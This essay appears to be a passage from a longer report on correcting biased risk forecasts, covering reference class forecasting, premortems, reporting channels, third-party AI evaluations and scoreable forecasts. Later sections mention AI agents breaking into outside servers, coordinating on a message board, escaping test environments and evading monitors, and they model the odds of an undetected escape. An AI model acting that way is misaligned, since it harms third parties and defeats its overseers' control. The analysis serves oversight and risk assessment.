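Kahneman and Tversky designed the formula for quantities such as book sales, so it is only approximate for probabilities. It also removes only part of any optimism that all the forecasters share. The trial leaders' average forecast was 72%, so a leader who says 80% is only 8 points more confident than average. Using those 8 points in the formula instead of the full 67 gives about 15%. To make this second correction, a company needs a record of its past forecasts as well as its past outcomes.

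Corrected forecasts also stay close to the average and rarely predict an exceptional outcome. Suppose an engineer finds a corroded valve and puts the chance of a serious leak this year at 30%. If the base rate is 1% and her forecasts have a predictiveness of 0.2, the formula lowers her forecast to about 7%. Kahneman and Tversky reply that a forecaster can predict a few exceptional cases correctly only by wrongly predicting many others. That may justify the lower number, but a 7% chance of a serious leak is still a good reason to inspect the valve.

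### Whether cost forecasts improved

Most tests of reference class forecasting apply it to finished projects to see how well it would have worked. Park instead studied budgets that British planners had set with it, and compared them with the budgets of earlier British projects and of American projects that used other methods.

| Projects | Number | Average overrun | Finished within budget | Intended share within budget |
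|---|---|---|---|---|
| British, before the method | 50 | 38% | Not given | Not given |
| British, with the method | 39 | 5% | 62% | 50% |
| American, without the method | 68 | 8% | 53% | 70% |

The fall from 38% to 5% probably exaggerates the benefit. The earlier British projects were public works of many kinds from the previous 20 years, while nearly all the later ones were roads. The American projects overran by only 8% without the method, though their budgets were supposed to be more generous. When Park adjusted the British budgets to the American standard, the British projects came in 5% under budget on average. The difference between the countries was then about 12 percentage points, which is still a substantial improvement.

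The British budgets also met their target. If each project had an even chance of staying within budget, at least 62% of the 39 projects would do so about one time in ten, so the result is consistent with good calibration. The American shortfall is much too large to be due to chance. Individual British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, so the method mostly removed the average bias and left a lot of uncertainty about any one project. Park also had to leave out cancelled projects, which may have included some of the worst.

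Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 studies of the method and found mixed but generally positive results. One study found no urgent need to switch to it in Iceland, where road planners' forecasts were already fairly accurate. A less biased cost forecast also doesn't guarantee a better decision. Another study, of 57 World Bank-financed hydropower projects, found that the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain.

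In 2009, Denmark's parliament approved 23.6 billion kroner to replace the country's railway signals. Planners had set the budget using reference class forecasting, but the project still failed to meet its objectives. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) argues that the method can't remove bias, because the people who produce the estimates have their own biases and interests.

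Project sponsors could defeat this kind of correction by lowering their estimates in advance. Cantarelli and colleagues cite data suggesting that planners should add 40% to a rail project's estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget. A sponsor who knows this can submit an estimate of $71 million instead of $100 million, and the correction then brings the budget back to about $100 million.

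Something like this may have happened with HS2, Britain's high-speed railway. In May 2026, the government put the railway's cost at £87.7 billion to £102.7 billion, far above the £35 billion to £45 billion (in 2019 prices) that the previous government had budgeted. Budzier (2026), in *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable*, blames immature designs and hopeful assumptions for a starting estimate that no added percentage could correct. His company supplied the reference class forecast, so he has a reason to blame the estimate rather than the forecast. According to an official review, the percentages were also too low.

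#### When there is no obvious reference class

AI companies face a more basic problem, because nobody knows which past events a new model's risks resemble. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with fusion power plants, which nobody has built before. One proposal is to compare these plants with other projects of similar novelty and complexity.

The choice of reference class can affect the corrected forecast more than anything the company knows about its model, so a company that wants a low forecast can get one by choosing a class with a low base rate. Suppose staff put the chance of a serious incident at 1%, and their forecasts have a predictiveness of 0.2. If the company compares the model with its own earlier releases and finds a base rate of 2%, the corrected forecast is 1.8%. If it uses the early years of other dangerous technologies and finds a base rate of 20%, the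 corrected forecast is 16.2%.

Small reference classes also make it hard to estimate the risk of rare events. In the UK government's *Peer review of optimism bias research report*, reviewers asked for better evidence that 20 to 30 past projects are enough, even for ordinary overruns. Thirty similar cases without a disaster would be weak evidence that the risk is low, since even with a disaster rate of 9.5%, there would be no disasters in 30 cases about 5% of the time.

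Kahneman and Tversky suggest that planners compare how far different inventions went over budget, since the costs themselves may have nothing in common. An AI company could likewise check how often it has had to raise an earlier risk rating, or how often outside testers have broken a safeguard that its staff considered sound. These base rates would show how much to trust the staff's confidence, though they wouldn't give the probability of a catastrophe.

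### Imagining that the plan has failed

Collins, in *The premortem*, describes the usual steps of a premortem, a method from the psychologist Gary Klein that needs no reference class. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly, and each team member writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out their reasons, starting with the project manager, who afterwards revises the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a team member who had said nothing before revealed that a piece of military software wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field.

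Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins traced this claim to a 1989 experiment in which people listed about 30% more reasons, but the researchers never checked whether the reasons were good.

Later experiments show more clearly that premortems make people less confident. When 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown, a premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. But the students who did a premortem regained the most confidence after they thought of solutions. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students judging a cybersecurity plan. In a second experiment, confidence fell no more in groups than among individuals working alone.

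Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and it may not change what they do. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 participants, who predicted sports results or pursued goals of their own. Those who did a premortem were less confident than those who imagined success, but they blamed more of their possible failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

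In the most encouraging experiment, which Collins also describes, teams drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel that didn't know which method each team had used judged that premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did. The scenario came from a real project, and the premortem teams also found more of the surprises that had damaged it.

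Asking people to describe a worst case seems to work less well. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000), students who had just described how an assignment could go as badly as possible predicted about the same finishing time as other students. They considered the worst case implausible. None of the students in that experiment expected to miss their deadline, but 20% did. People did take pessimistic scenarios into account when they predicted someone else's finishing time, so our chemical company might learn more by having staff from another plant imagine the failure.

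An AI company could run a premortem before a risky test, in which another team assumes that the company's agents broke into a stranger's servers and explains how it happened. "Nobody was monitoring the test" seems an obvious answer after OpenAI's experience, but we can't know whether anyone would have given it in June. Premortems can uncover dangers that have no precedent, but they produce a list of things to check rather than a probability.

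### Getting information to the people who decide

Better reasoning can't make up for facts that the forecaster never hears. Anonymous forecasts let junior staff contradict their managers without speaking up in a meeting. Google's prediction markets, for example, beat the company's own experts. But Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* notes that trials at Google, Microsoft and several intelligence agencies were all small and had mixed success.

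Producing a forecast is also easier than getting anyone to use it. Google started a second internal prediction market in 2020. According to a summary of *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (Schwartz, 2024), employees made plenty of predictions, but the organizers struggled to turn them into something decision-makers could act on. For example, a manager who learns that a product has a 30% chance of being late still doesn't know what to fix.

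A protected channel for concerns lets an employee report a specific danger to somebody outside their chain of command without risking their job. It may be most useful when several people have seen the same problem. If 20 employees have noticed a faulty alarm and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 33%. If protection raises each person's chance to 10%, that figure rises to 88%. But if only one employee has noticed the fault, it will probably still go unreported.

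At AI companies, the people who know most about a danger may work in very small teams. If only three people understand a monitoring system, colleagues could guess who wrote an anonymous report about it. The company could let staff report to an outside reviewer, who could ask about the system as part of a wider inquiry to avoid revealing the source.

Managers still have to act on the warnings they receive. Engineers openly recommended delaying Challenger's last launch, and their managers overruled them. Budzier writes that bad news about the HS2 railway spread slowly and that ministers heard a more optimistic account than the figures justified. The National Audit Office's public advice was also slow to take effect. In 2018, it recommended publishing HS2's cost as a range instead of a single number, and the government adopted the idea in 2026.

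A company could therefore require managers to answer each serious concern in writing by a fixed date. Managers could still reject a concern, but their answer would prove that they had received it. The leaders who handled July's outage at OpenAI might have learned about the agents' message board from such a report, but only if somebody had recognized that the board was worth reporting.

### Making misreporting harder

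These methods don't help if the people in charge know the risk but report a lower one. Then someone else has to check their claim, or they need a reason to be honest.

Outside checking of AI companies is still limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge the companies' safety claims, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that companies cite in 75 public reports on their models, and found that the companies had done 68% of them internally. Some of the outside evaluators received money from companies whose models they helped evaluate.

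Reviewers also depend on companies for access. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that an evaluator needs to examine both the system and its context, which is difficult when the company keeps the model private. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists most of METR's recent model evaluations as partnerships with the developer. One exception was an evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that many questions remain about the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence.

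#### What companies do with the findings

A review can identify a danger without leading to any change. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and counted 1,120 findings about leading AI models. Of these, 211 pointed to a credible safety hazard in an identifiable company's model, as defined by AI companies' own safety frameworks, and 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk.

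The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of those 179 findings (86%). A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and said that it was responding to the finding. Governments took up 40 of the 211 hazards (19%) in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

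The 86% may overstate how many dangers companies ignored. A company may have fixed a problem quietly to avoid helping attackers, or fixed it without crediting the evaluator. Some findings may also have concerned the same flaw in different models, so the 154 missing responses may represent fewer than 154 separate failures. Outsiders can't distinguish a quiet repair from no repair, but they could if reviewers had the right to test again after three months and publish the result. The Belfer Center recommends formal rules for this kind of follow-up, as in the food, drug and energy industries.

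*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues against these regimes altogether because they let companies carry on until somebody else shows that a system is dangerous, when companies should have to show that it is safe. This is a serious objection to treating a lack of findings as permission to continue, especially since the UK AI Security Institute says that its own evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of safety. The objection is weaker against reviews of a company's own risk report, because there the company has to make the case for safety and the reviewer looks for flaws in it.

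#### Publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to confirm or disprove, and that nobody has settled how to measure the risk. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

Cotra expects publication to help companies copy each other's safety methods, since legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share details privately. Outside scientists, who gain less than employees do from fast development, could also join the debate. Readers could judge the evaluators as well, which would make it harder for a company to hire a lenient one.

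If a company published the evidence behind its rating of its own risk, a reader who disagreed could calculate a different rating. But the company can only publish evidence that exists, and it may search less thoroughly if it has to publish everything it finds. Some evidence would also help competitors or attackers, so companies will redact it, as Anthropic did with METR's study of Anthropic's research. Cotra acknowledges that METR itself didn't publish the prompts it used to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

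#### Penalties and bonuses

Crikey's *Why do transport projects always run over cost estimates* (2013) quotes Flyvbjerg as saying that some forecasts are so misleading that "we need to consider not only firing the forecasters but suing them too". He added that a few forecasters might even deserve prison.

A bad outcome doesn't prove that a forecast was dishonest. Some plants that truthfully report a 1% risk will have accidents, so a penalty for being wrong would fall on honest companies. Penalizing only underestimates also encourages exaggeration, which may be one reason banks' forecasts of trading losses were once so cautious. It would be fairer to punish a company for hiding evidence, or for publishing a figure well below its own internal estimate, but proving either requires access to internal documents.

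Paying forecasters according to their Brier scores avoids this problem in principle, since honesty pays best on average. But this hardly works for catastrophes. Suppose executives receive a bonus of $1 million multiplied by one minus their Brier score. If they believe that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% but report 0.1%, the lie reduces their expected bonus by

$1,000,000 × (0.01 − 0.001)² = $81

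The reassuring figure is probably worth far more to the company than that.

### Forecasts that can be scored

AI companies can still make scoreable forecasts about smaller events connected to a catastrophe. Kahneman and Tversky report that weather forecasters were well calibrated about the next day's temperature, and attribute their calibration to constant repetition and quick feedback. A company could get some of the same practice by forecasting the following kinds of event.

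| Kind of event | Example of a question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security incidents | Will any agent get out of its test environment before 1 July? | A company that monitors less will record fewer incidents |
| Capability thresholds | Will the next model solve more than half of a named set of hacking tasks? | The company may choose an easy test or change the threshold |
| Monitoring failures | How many of 200 staged attacks will the monitors miss? | Real attacks may differ from staged ones |

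An outside reviewer should write the questions and judge the outcomes, so that the company can't fill the list with easy questions. The reviewer could keep forecasts that might help an attacker confidential until the forecast date has passed.

A bias would show up fairly quickly. Suppose a company forecasts 40 unwelcome events in a year, gives each a 10% chance, and ten of them happen. If the forecasts were right and the events independent, ten or more would happen in only about one in 200 such years. The evidence would be much weaker if one software flaw had caused six of the ten. The reviewer could also forecast the same 40 events before seeing the company's answers, which would finally give an insider's and an outsider's forecast of the same hazards.

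Staged attacks are especially useful because the company can test its forecasts without waiting for an accident in which someone could be hurt. If staff expect the monitors to miss 10 of 200 staged attacks and the monitors miss 40, the company learns that its safeguard fails four times as often as expected.

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from these events is harder. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous in 10% of years, containment fails in 10% of attempts, and the monitors miss 10% of the agents that escape. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.1% chance of an undetected escape each year. But an agent clever enough to escape may also be good at evading monitors. If the monitors miss half of such agents, the chance is 0.5%. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this connection, so some of the staged attacks should try to defeat both containment and monitoring.

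Accuracy on smaller events may also reveal little about accuracy on larger ones, as the organizers of the 2022 tournament on existential risks found. A poor record on escapes and missed attacks would still be a strong reason to distrust a company's rating of "low", because it would show that the staff misjudge the safeguards the rating depends on. A good record would be less informative, since the company could still be wrong about a danger that none of the questions covered.
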